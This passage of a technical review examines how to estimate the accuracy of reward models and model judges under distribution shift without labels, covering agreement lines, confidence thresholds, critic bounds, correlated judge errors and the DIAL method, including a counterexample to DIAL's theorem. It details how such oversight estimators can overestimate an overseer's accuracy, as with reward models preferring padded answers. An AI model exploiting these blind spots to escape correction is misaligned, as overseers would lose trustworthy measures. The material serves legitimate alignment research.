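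Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, treat a strong model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different personas. Alignment changes how often the model uses each concept, and weak labels indicate, with some bias, which one the developer wants. Under these assumptions, training on the weak labels leaves a systematic error that no amount of data removes. Label refinement, in which the strong model sees weakly labelled examples and writes new labels, can reduce this error but still gives some weight to the wrong concepts.

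A third procedure does converge to the right answer in their theory. It learns the concepts from the strong model's own outputs and uses the weak labels only to choose among them. In a small test, they used weak labels to teach GPT-4o mini a persona. Training on the labels reduced the model's accuracy, while refinement kept the accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The third procedure grouped GPT-4o mini's outputs and fine-tuned the model on the group closest to the weak labels. This transferred the persona without reducing accuracy.

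The proof assumes that the weak version of each concept is closer to its true counterpart than to any other concept. This is plausible for personas but could fail in oversight. If raters consistently prefer a confident false proof to a hesitant correct one, their labels may be closer to "convincing to raters" than to "correct", and the procedure would choose the wrong concept.

### Predicting the result from representations

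Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, predict which supervisors will produce good students from the two models' features alone. Their theory asks how far a student's predictions will be from those of the same model trained on true labels. For n inputs with true labels y, the average squared difference is approximately

‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

The matrix P_w keeps the part of y that the weak model can express with its main features, so (I − P_w)y is the part the weak model gets wrong. P_s then keeps the part of those errors that the strong model can express, which is the part it learns from the weak labels.

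In their toy example, the true label y and a noise term ζ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The weak model's main feature mixes the two, and its error is 0.4y − 0.49ζ, with an average square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The strong model's main feature is y itself, so on new inputs the student keeps the 0.4y error without the noise, and its average squared error is 0.16. The student still fits the weak labels almost perfectly on its training examples, because it memorises the noise using many minor features that have little effect on new inputs. The disagreement between the student and the weak model would therefore be near zero on the training examples, suggesting no improvement, but on new inputs it is 0.24, which equals the improvement.

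To remove the true labels from the formula, Xue and colleagues take the worst case over all possible labels. The resulting number, ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, requires only unlabelled inputs and access to both models' features. They tested it in three settings, each with one strong model and many supervisors:

- 150 small transformers supervised a larger model on three molecular datasets.
- 22 text-embedding models supervised a stronger one on two sets of moral judgments.
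- 28 language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension.

In every setting, student error was lower when the new measure was lower, and the rank correlations were strong. This held even for Qwen-7B, where training changed the whole network and the theory no longer strictly applied. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, the size of the model's internal representation predicted student error poorly, but the new measure still predicted it.

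This is the best evidence that a theory can rank weak supervisors without labels from the task. However, the measure doesn't estimate the student's accuracy or predict whether the student will beat its supervisor. It also has two settings, a cutoff for the main features and a regularization strength, which a developer without labels could not tune against results. Ranking supervisors by size is also a weak baseline. A developer who has true labels for training the supervisors could hold some out and rank the supervisors by their accuracy on those, which would be harder to beat.

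The result is compatible with Li and Cai's two worlds because Xue and colleagues assume that the supervisor learned from true labels by a known method, so its predictions carry information about the truth. Li and Cai prove that such knowledge narrows the set of possible truths, though not always to one. Without that assumption the ranking can fail, because the measure depends on the supervisor's features and not on its labels. Two supervisors with the same features get the same score even if one learned from accurate labels and the other from labels that favour long answers. The measure can't be computed for human raters, because nobody can extract the feature vectors behind their judgments.

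## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Some researchers estimate target accuracy directly instead of bounding the target error, using regularities in how trained networks behave under real shifts. The impossibility results still apply, so each method works only where its regularity holds.

### Accuracy and agreement on a line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that when many models are trained on the same dataset, plotting their accuracy on a shifted target against their accuracy on the source often gives points close to a straight line, whatever the architecture, training settings or amount of data. The pattern held for variants of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for satellite and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker on some artificially corrupted images and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

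The line is straighter on the probit scale. The probit Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 0.994 and 97.7% becomes 2. With slope a and intercept b,

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

If a = 0.8, b = −0.2 and a model's source accuracy is 84%, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.994 − 0.2 = 0.595, which converts back to a target accuracy of about 72%.

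Fitting this line directly takes target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around that. They measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which needs no labels, and found that agreement on the target follows agreement on the source along nearly the same line as accuracy. Their procedure is:

1. Train at least three models and measure each one's accuracy on held-out source labels.
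2. For every pair of models, measure how often they agree on source inputs and on target inputs.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a straight line.
4. If the points lie close to the line, apply its slope and intercept to each model's source accuracy.

Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of source inputs and 79.5% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 80% and 68.2%. The line through these points has slope 0.8 and intercept −0.2, which gives the 72% above.

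A refined version also uses each pair of models' distance from the line. If two models are both 84% accurate on the source and agree on 85% of source inputs, the line predicts about 74% agreement on the target. If they agree on only 70% of target inputs, the refined version lowers their estimated accuracy from 72% to 69%.

On eight shifts where agreement followed a line, the refined version's average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points, inside the five-point standard for a useful estimate. On Camelyon17 and a set of wildlife photographs, where agreement did not follow a line, the error was about 5 points. The largest error among the eight came from CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of CIFAR-10. The agreement and accuracy lines both fitted almost perfectly there, but they differed. For a model with 84% source accuracy, the agreement line gives 73% and the accuracy line 68%. A good fit is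 therefore useful evidence that the method will work, but it doesn't prove that the two lines match.

### Fine-tuned language models

Developers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model for a short time, and several copies made this way may give nearly the same answers. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ: giving each copy random starting weights for its linear head, shuffling the order of the training data, and training each copy on a different random 10% of the data.

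Only random heads reliably put agreement on the same line as accuracy. With the other two methods, the copies agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, so the fitted line underestimated the drop in accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 15% with random heads, 37% with shuffled data and 36% with different subsets. These errors are relative to the accuracy, so a 15% error at 60% accuracy is 9 points. On questions about Amazon reviews, the errors were 6%, 10% and 16%, in the same order.

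The study offers no theory of why the head matters. One plausible reason is that source data barely constrain some of the head's weights, so differences in their starting values persist through training and can change the model's answers in a new domain. Reward models suit this method because developers normally replace the language model's output layer with a new head anyway.

The researchers also combined models built from eleven base models in the GPT, OPT and Llama families. On language tasks, the accuracies of all these models fell on one line, and agreement between models followed the same line. The table gives relative errors for this mixed group on text and for random heads on images. The last column shows results for an alternative method that uses each model's confidence.

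| Shift | Agreement line | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, new dataset | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| Questions on New York Times articles | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Questions on Reddit posts | 3.6% | 19.1% |
| Questions on Amazon reviews | 3.6% | 24.4% |
| Satellite images, new places and years | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Photographs and drawings to artworks | 17.8% | 38.5% |

These are good results for text, though the comparison on questions is imperfect because the confidence method had to predict a stricter score. The table also leaves out every shift on which agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less, where R² measures how well a line fits. The errors on those shifts ranged from 10% to 74%, and R² did not predict their size. Camelyon17 had an R² of 0.59 and an error of 10%, while one kind of blur on CIFAR-100 images had an R² of 0.93 and an error of 66%. A developer should therefore discard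 the estimate whenever R² is 0.95 or less.

The method also failed on checkpoints of the language model OLMo 7B that the researchers tested without fine-tuning. Developers use prompted judges without fine-tuning too. The researchers did not study long-form generation, and long responses make up much of what reward models score.

### Confidence thresholds

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a rival method, average thresholded confidence, that needs only one model. A reward model's confidence in a choice depends on the gap between the scores it gives the two options. Suppose it judges 72% of labelled source pairs correctly. The developer finds the gap that exactly 72% of source pairs exceed, say 0.8, and then counts how many target pairs exceed it. If 61% do, the estimated target accuracy is 61%.

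The method allows some pairs above the threshold to be wrong and some below it to be right. It sets the threshold so that these two groups are equally large on the source, and assumes that they stay equal on the target.

With thousands of target pairs, the count is very precise, so nearly all the error comes from that assumption. The average error was between 0.8 and 4.9 points on most of the image datasets and 1.6 points on Amazon reviews, but 7.1 points on online comments. It rose to between 7 and 18 points on four datasets where the target contained new kinds of things within familiar categories, such as animal species absent from the training images, though every other method that Garg and colleagues tried did worse. Moving an overseer to new kinds of tasks is more like this case than like adding blur to photographs.

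Garg and colleagues analysed a toy problem with one reliable feature and one misleading feature that usually points to the right answer. If the only change in the target is how often the misleading feature points to the right answer, the method's estimate is exactly right with enough data. If the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the target, the estimate can be too high. Dividing all the model's raw scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, improved most estimates on tasks with many classes, but it can't help with preference pairs because it leaves the order of the gaps unchanged.

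*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) describes a reward model for music that became confidently wrong under a shift. The developers first trained the model on AI-generated preference labels. Its loss stayed stable on held-out AI-labelled data but rose substantially on human-labelled data, while its accuracy changed much less. Such confident mistakes lie above the threshold, so they count toward the estimated accuracy.

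### A critic that tries to disagree

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) aim for a conservative prediction. They start from the identity that a model's target error equals its source error plus the difference between how often it disagrees with the true labelling rule, y*, on the target and on the source.

Nobody knows y* on the target, so they train a substitute, the critic. It is a linear classifier on the model's features, and training pushes it to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The difference between its two disagreement rates is the disagreement discrepancy. The method assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

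target error ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + √((n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples.

Suppose a reward model is wrong on 10% of source pairs, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of source pairs and 22% of target pairs. With 5,000 pairs from each domain and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.05, so the bound on target error is 0.10 + (0.22 − 0.05) + 0.05 = 0.32. Noisy labels loosen the bound by raising the measured source error. At InstructGPT's source error of 0.28, the same critic gives a bound of 0.50, which is the error rate of random guessing.

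The classical HΔH divergence covers every pair of rules in the class, while this method fixes the trained model and searches for one alternative rule, the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the true rule isn't chosen to maximize its discrepancy with a particular model, so a critic trained to do so will usually have a larger discrepancy than the true rule. The argument is reasonable but can't be proved, because the assumption it supports is equivalent to the bound itself, up to sampling error.

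They tested it on 11 image datasets. Leaving aside models trained to hide the domain, the results were:

| Method | Average error (points) | Shifts where accuracy was not overestimated | Average overestimate on the others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| Critic on final outputs | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Same, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |
| Critic on all features | 28.1 | 100% | none |

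Confidence thresholds overestimated accuracy on 70% of shifts, and the overestimates grew as the true accuracy fell. A developer using them to decide whether to trust an overseer would get the largest overestimates in the domains where the overseer was least accurate. The critic's bounds stayed valid even where accuracy dropped by 70 percentage points.

However, the more useful of the two critics, which uses the classifier's final outputs (one number per class), doesn't work for reward models. For a preference pair, a reward model's final output is a single number, the score gap. A linear critic that respects the order of the responses can only keep or reverse the sign of that gap, so its discrepancy is always zero and the bound doesn't account for the shift at all. A developer would have to use all the features, or a reduced set of them, and accept much looser bounds.

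Discrepancy bounds are less reliable for models trained to hide the domain. A critic with a large discrepancy agrees with the model in one domain and disagrees in the other, so it could also detect the domain. Training that removes such detectors from the features also removes these critics, even if the true rule still differs. For these models, the share of valid bounds from final outputs fell from 98.9% to 75%. A low discrepancy is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for a reward model that learned to ignore the domain.

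### Divergence as a predictor

Divergence could still predict lost accuracy well, even though it gave a poor guarantee. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, tested this with sentiment classifiers for 23 kinds of reviews, which gave 506 source-target pairs. For each source, they fitted a line relating divergence to the known loss of accuracy on other labelled domains, then used it to predict the loss on a new domain.

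"To Annotate or Not? Predicting Performance Drop under Domain Shift" measured divergence with a domain classifier on the sentiment model's last layer. The predicted accuracy drop was off by 2.15 points on average and 4.6 at worst, compared with 5.2 and 12.8 when always predicting the average drop. About three labelled domains were enough for an acceptable prediction. On part-of-speech tagging, where accuracy drops varied little, the method only reduced the error from the baseline's 1.06 points to 0.89.

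The method failed when Elsahar and Gallé marked each review's domain with a meaningless tag at the start. Its average error rose to 4.6 points, slightly worse than the 4.35 from always predicting the average loss. The model's confidence still predicted the loss to within 2.8 points. Korean script is a naturally occurring tag of this kind. Deeper sentiment models were less sensitive to the tag, probably because their last layers had discarded it.

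*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) reached a more negative conclusion. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers and checked whether the terms of the classical bound could rank them by target error. Two versions of the bound had rank correlations of about 0.50 with target error when they included the joint error λ, which requires target labels, but only 0.14 and 0.15 without it. Source error alone had a correlation of 0.71, so adding the divergence made the ranking much worse.

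λ was usually small, but the bounds were loose because the divergence was large. The networks often worked well in both domains while keeping them easy to tell apart. A simpler measure, the average uncertainty of a network's predictions on target inputs, did better than the theory, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Combining it with source error in one formula raised the correlation to 0.78.

The two studies asked different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Elsahar and Gallé predicted which targets would cause the largest drop in a given model's performance, while Vedantam and colleagues predicted which of many models would do best on a given target. Divergence worked well for the first task when labelled domains were available to set its scale, but poorly for the second. In oversight, divergence may therefore help a developer decide which of several languages needs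 labels most, but it is a poor way to choose among reward models for one language.

Researchers are still trying to reduce the need for labelled domains. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on the shifts and accuracies of many models, so that it needs only a few adaptation steps for a new model. Those steps still use labelled data, and the evaluator can only learn from kinds of shift that somebody has labelled.

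### Reward models and model judges

Direct tests of these estimators on reward models are hard to find. Nearly all the evidence comes from images, sentiment and short questions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that even in ordinary machine learning, researchers have mostly studied performance estimation under strong assumptions about where the distribution shift originates. Work on model judges has concentrated on the related question of how much weight to give their agreement.

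Disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can be, without any assumptions. If two judges choose differently on 40% of pairs, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates sum to at least 40% and they cannot both be 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm that needs no labels. It works out every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their answers, including those in which their errors are correlated. If none of these meets the required standard, at least one judge must be failing. But judges that always agree could all be right every time or wrong every time, so the alarm does not go off.

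Agreement would be strong evidence if judges made mistakes independently, and they don't. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For k = 10 and ρ = 0.21, this is about 3.5, the figure they report. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies.

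*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even smaller benefit, with nine judges providing only two effective votes, and the best single judge beat the panel's majority vote. Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised judges and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised judge. Some of this overlap may reflect unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters, which the study could not separate from shared flaws in the judges.

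*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a systematic bias in accuracies measured with a strong judge's labels, which a developer could use in place of the missing target labels. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. They also underrated more accurate models, and some overrated models from their own provider. If the overseer under test shares the judge's mistakes, its measured accuracy will be too high on the cases where it needs correction.

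### When every model makes the same mistake

Shared errors are harder to detect in preference data than in most of the benchmarks above. A preference comparison has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree. When a task has 1,000 possible answers, two wrong models often give different answers, and a fall in accuracy shows up as disagreement.

Suppose three reward models learn from raters who like long answers. On the source, longer answers really are better, so this preference costs nothing. The models are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, with independent errors. In the target, the longer answer is padded and worse in 30% of pairs, and all three models choose it. On the remaining pairs they are as accurate as before, so their true accuracies are 63%, 56% and 49%. Their agreement goes up:

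| Pair of models, by source accuracy | Agreement on source | Agreement on target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 74% | 82% |
| 90% and 70% | 66% | 76% |
| 80% and 70% | 62% | 73% |

On the probit scale, these three points fall almost exactly on a line with slope 0.84 and intercept 0.37. The agreement method would therefore pass its own check and estimate target accuracies of 93%, 86% and 79%, each 30 points too high. Training more copies with random heads would not help if every copy learned the same preference from the labels. Confidence thresholds could also fail, because the models may assign high confidence to the padded answer being better.

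A critic is more likely to reveal the danger here. If the features represent quality separately from length, a critic that relies on quality alone would agree with the reward model on the source and disagree with it on the padded pairs, which would raise the discrepancy by up to 0.30.

Even the critic fails if the raters also preferred padded answers on the source domain and the reward model learned that preference. The reward model's measured source error then leaves out every mistake it copied from the raters, so all the methods above start from an accuracy that is too high.

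Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can also make source and target accuracy negatively correlated, so that models with higher source accuracy do worse on the target. They proved a lower bound on target error for linear classifiers, which explains when this can happen. If it happened with reward models, choosing the one with the best source score would select a poor one.

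A developer could detect errors as large as those in the example with a few reliable labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. With 100 trusted target pairs, a developer could measure the best model's 63% accuracy to within about nine points, which is precise enough to reject the estimate of 93%.

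## Experiments that train reward models to ignore the domain

A developer can also try to keep accuracy from falling in a new domain by training the network to represent both domains similarly, as the classical bound suggests. Wu and Choudhury applied this idea to reward models with DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language).

### How DIAL works

DIAL measures the difference between the domains with the Wasserstein distance, W₁. If each distribution were a pile of sand, W₁ would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels.

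Suppose the network maps every source response to the number 0 and every target response to 3, so W₁ is 3. If training moves the target responses to 1, W₁ falls to 1. A classifier can separate the domains perfectly before and after this move, so a classifier-based divergence stays at its maximum of 2 and gives training no signal that the gap has narrowed. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017) proposed training with W₁ for this reason in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*. Across 12 transfers between kinds of Amazon reviews, their method averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a classifier-based method and 77.8% for no adaptation. They searched over many settings and reported each method's best result, which a developer without target labels could not have identified.

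An equivalent definition makes W₁ possible to estimate from samples:

W₁(S, T) = max over f of (average of f over S − average of f over T)

Here f can be any function whose output changes by no more than the distance its input moves. In DIAL, a small network called the critic learns f.

Wu and Choudhury took Gemma-2B, a small open language model, and replaced its output layer with two heads that read its embedding, a vector of 2,048 numbers. One head is the critic and the other is a linear reward head. Training repeats three steps:

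1. Freeze the language model and train the critic to score source responses above target responses. A penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1, so the gap between its two average scores approximates W₁.
2. Freeze the critic and change the language model's embeddings to shrink that gap.
3. Train the reward head and the language model on the labelled source pairs, with the usual Bradley–Terry penalty.

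### Results in four kinds of transfer

The first transfer went from English Reddit answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, using three forums on legal advice, science and simple explanations. The second went from formal rewrites of the English posts, produced by another language model, to the original posts. The third started from only ten labelled pairs of safe and unsafe replies, with 130,000 unlabelled examples of the same kind as the target. The last went from fragments of student arguments, 10 to 100 words long, to whole essays of 200 to 600 words.

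The table compares DIAL with ordinary training on source labels, training on target labels, and the better of two rival methods. One rival trains the reward model to write the preferred source responses as well as score them, and the other trains it to predict target text.

| Transfer | Source labels only | Better rival | DIAL | Target labels | Source and target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
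| English to three languages | 62.1% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| Formal to informal posts | 67.1% | 65.3% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Ten labelled pairs to the full dataset | 84.5% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Fragments to essays (correlation with human scores) | 0.516 | 0.567 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 0.860 |

The most impressive result is cross-lingual, where DIAL matched a reward model trained on labels in the target language. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 points in Korean, 3.7 in Thai and 3.0 in Chinese. It rose in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. The exception was the simple-explanations forum in Chinese, where training on English alone already matched training on Chinese labels. Each test set had 1,000 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about three points. The three languages also shared the same questions, so the nine results are weaker evidence than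 nine separate tests would be.

DIAL matched the target-trained model, but neither reached English-level accuracy. On the original English posts from the same forums, a reward model trained on target labels averaged 72.7%, about seven points more than its counterparts in the other languages. The translations may have lost some of what made one answer better, or Gemma-2B may understand those languages less well, and DIAL can't fix either problem.

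In both Reddit experiments, each altered answer kept the votes of the original, so the standard of judgment stayed the same by construction.

The labelled pairs in the ten-pair experiment come from the target distribution, so there is no domain shift and the true W₁ is zero. The gain comes from the unlabelled examples, which show where the natural groups of responses lie. Ten pairs do not always identify those groups well. With three different sets of ten, DIAL scored 85.2%, 96.5% and 94.3%.

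Moving from fragments to essays is the closest of the four to overseeing work that is too long to label, and DIAL did worst there. It raised the correlation from 0.516 to 0.577, which closes 18% of the gap to the 0.857 reached with essay labels. Both rival methods reached 0.567, which is within the variation between training runs. On rank correlation, the rival method that learned to write source responses scored 0.562 and DIAL scored 0.556, even though the rival method did not train on essays. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the essays were too different from the fragments for their embeddings to align. The standard for a good response may also have changed, since an essay can be badly organised even if each of its fragments is good.

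### Which features matching removes

In a further test of DIAL, Wu and Choudhury trained reward models to pick the odd one out from lists of five foods, four from one category and one from another. A model trained only on lists of four fruits and one other food can learn the rule "not a fruit" instead of "different from the rest". On lists of four snacks and one other food, "not a fruit" would score about 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing, because the model has to guess when none of the five items is a fruit and always picks a snack when the other food is a fruit.

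Across 20 transfers between five categories, accuracy averaged 31.8% with ordinary training and 55.9% with DIAL, which did better in every transfer. In the transfer from fruit to snacks, DIAL raised accuracy from 9.1% to 45.5%.

The frequencies of the two features probably explain this. In the fruit lists, one item in five is "not a fruit", but in the snack lists nearly every item is, so the critic can use this feature to tell the domains apart, and training suppresses it. One item in five is "different from the rest" in both domains, so the critic can't use that feature and training doesn't suppress it.

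By the same reasoning, DIAL would not remove a misleading feature that is equally common in both domains. Suppose raters of English answers favour long ones. Translation leaves the mix of long and short answers about the same, so a reward model could still score long answers higher in Korean even if the embeddings matched perfectly.

A penalty on differences between domains can also make a model worse on the source domain. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) studied such penalties in language models trained on several versions of a prompt, only some of which had a reliable reward. A penalty that treated all versions equally could close the gap by making the model worse on the reliable ones. The paper's method uses the reliable versions as a fixed reference, so the penalty acts directly only on the others. DIAL's only protection against this problem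 is its training on source pairs, which counteracts the matching of domains if it lowers source accuracy.

Wu and Choudhury also tested DIAL during reinforcement learning, where the language model's responses change as it trains. They trained a small language model on 227 borderline prompts, such as how to "kill" a computer process, to teach it when to comply and when to refuse. After each pass through the prompts, DIAL adapted the reward model to the language model's latest responses. The language model improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on a held-out test. Each prompt had a fixed, known right choice, so the experiment could measure true performance but could not test a change in the standard of judgment.

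### DIAL's theorem and a counterexample

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a theorem:

target error ≤ source error + 2K · ¼ · W₁

The error on a pair is the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong response, σ(r(loser) − r(winner)). K limits how fast the reward can change as the input changes, and ¼ is the steepest slope of σ. The bound contains no joint error λ, so a developer could estimate it without target labels. However, a small example shows that the bound is false, and it would contradict the impossibility results if it were correct.

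Suppose each response is a single number and the reward is r(y) = 5y, so K is 5. The source has one pair, 0 and 1, and raters prefer 1. The target also has one pair, 0.01 and 1.01, but raters prefer 0.01.

- The source error is σ(0 − 5) = 0.007.
- Every response moves by 0.01 between the domains, so W₁ is 0.01 and the second term is 2 × 5 × ¼ × 0.01 = 0.025.
- The bound on target error is therefore about 0.03.
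- The true target error is σ(5.05 − 0.05) = 0.993.

This doesn't require raters to change their standard. A single true reward function can give a reward of 0 to the responses 0 and 1.01, and a reward of 1 to the responses 0.01 and 1.

The mistake is in how the proof handles the order of the two responses. It replaces the loser and the winner with a first and a second response, then treats the error as a smooth function of the two. If the responses can come in either order, the function is smooth but doesn't measure error, since it averages exactly ½ for every reward model when the order is random. If the loser always comes first, the order depends on the true preferences, and a tiny change in the responses can reverse it, so the function need not be smooth. A second gap is that the proof averages over the other response in each pair and uses the same averaged function for both domains, even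 though that response comes from a different distribution in each.

Comparing winners with winners and losers with losers would make the bound valid. In the example, the winner moves from 1 to 0.01 and the loser from 0 to 1.01, for a total distance of 2, so the corrected bound is about 2.5, which is true but uninformative. Sorting target responses into winners and losers also requires target labels.

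Shen and colleagues avoided the mistake in the theorem that DIAL adapts. Their bound for ordinary two-way classification is

target error ≤ source error + 2K · W₁ + λ

An earlier paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016), derived Wasserstein bounds for a different class of rules. Shen and colleagues assume that every rule in their class is smooth. A rule with a moderate slope cannot give opposite answers to two nearly identical pairs, so in the example λ is close to 1 and the bound holds. DIAL's theorem has no term for disagreement about the labels.

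The developer could not drop this term just by assuming that the true reward is also smooth. Suppose the inputs 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01 have true rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. This function changes no faster than its input, but it gives the same preferences as before, because both choices are close calls. The developer would also have to assume that most target pairs have a clear winner.

Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure in discussing DIAL's limitations. The correct choice is a vegetable among fruit in the source domain and a fruit among vegetables in the target domain. They note that the model could align the embeddings, learn "not a fruit", and do well on the source without learning the intended concept. If every comparison contains one fruit and one vegetable, half the responses are fruit in both domains. The W₁ distance between the domains is then zero for an embedding that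 encodes only "fruit" or "vegetable", and the reward model can be right on every source pair and wrong on every target pair. They propose more varied target data, which would help if it broke the symmetry between the two categories.

A valid theorem of this form would still give weak guarantees for preference data. A misranked pair has an error of at least 0.5, so the share of misranked pairs can be up to twice the average error. Suppose a reward model assigns a probability of 70% to the response it ranks higher in every source pair, and its ranking is right 70% of the time. Its average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Even if W₁ were zero, the theorem would allow the model to misrank 84% of target pairs.

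Lowering W₁ also doesn't necessarily lower the bound. Halving every number in the embeddings would halve W₁, but the reward head would need weights twice as large to give the same rewards, so K would double and K · W₁ would not change.

### One prediction made in advance

Wu and Choudhury used the theory to make one prediction, that a mix of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples should work best when the total number is fixed. In their analysis, the source error has a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√N_src, where N_src is the number of source examples. The error in the estimated W₁ shrinks as 1/√N_src + 1/√N_tgt, where N_tgt is the number of target examples. They tested the prediction on legal advice in Korean, and performance peaked at about 60% source and 40% target.

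The theory doesn't supply the constants for its three terms, and the location of the predicted peak depends on them. If the constants are equal, the sum is proportional to 2/√N_src + 1/√N_tgt, which is lowest at 61% source, and the agreement looks even better. Making the target term four times as important would move the predicted peak to 39% source. Wu and Choudhury predicted only that a peak would exist, which was likely anyway because unlabelled Korean text had already improved accuracy, and a model with no source labels would have no preferences to learn from.

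The DIAL paper did not predict the size of any gain in the four transfers. It explained the differences only afterwards, suggesting, for example, that Chinese improved least because Gemma-2B had probably seen more of it in pretraining. The theory motivated a method that worked in several cases, but a developer would have had to label some essays to find out whether DIAL would help with them.

### Preference tuning in a new domain

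A reward model matters mostly through its effect on the model it trains. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared language models trained on preferences in five ways. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that use a separate reward model, while DPO, KTO and ORPO train the language model directly on the labelled responses. All the comparisons include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate written answers.

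The experiments trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and tested three shifts: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. For the first two shifts, another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged how often responses were better than human-written references. For the third, an automatic filter counted unsafe replies.

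The table shows the summarization results for Llama. "Source only" means that both fine-tuning and preference training used Reddit data. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between 16 summaries of the same news article.

| Method | Reddit win rate, source only | News win rate, source only | News win rate, pseudo-labels | Diversity, source only | Diversity, pseudo-labels |
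|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 83.4% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 85.2% | 38.3% | 78.5% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 83.0% | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 82.4% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 80.2% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Win rates are lower on news than on Reddit partly because the news references are harder to beat. The untrained Llama beat the references 45% of the time on Reddit but only 16% on news. The gain from preference training over SFT in each domain is a fairer measure of transfer. DPO added 25.6 points to the win rate on Reddit and 2.2 on news, so almost none of its gain from the preference labels carried over. PPO lowered the Reddit win rate by 15 points but raised the news win rate by 24.

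A small gap between source and target performance can hide how little the training achieved in the target domain. Karouzos and colleagues found small gaps between engineering questions, the source, and cooking questions, the target, and they conclude that helpfulness is largely insensitive to this shift. But the untrained Llama already won 61.4% of comparisons on the cooking questions, and models trained with the five methods on source preferences alone won between 58.0% and 62.0%. DPO raised the win rate on the engineering questions from 54.6% to 64.0%, but its gain on the cooking questions was less than one point.

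The study compared methods without predicting which would transfer, and its results would have been hard to predict. ORPO had the lowest news win rate of the five methods on Llama, at 35.3%, but the highest on OLMo, at 54.0%, with the same source and target data. Fine-tuning Llama on news summaries and then Reddit summaries gave a news win rate of 56.4%, while the reverse order gave 35.2%. A divergence between the two datasets is the same in either order, so it could not have predicted this difference.

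### What pseudo-labels recovered and cost

Karouzos and colleagues made pseudo-labels for the target domain by having a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, write new responses to the target prompts. They marked every new response as better than the original human one, without judging each pair, and trained the smaller models on these pairs.

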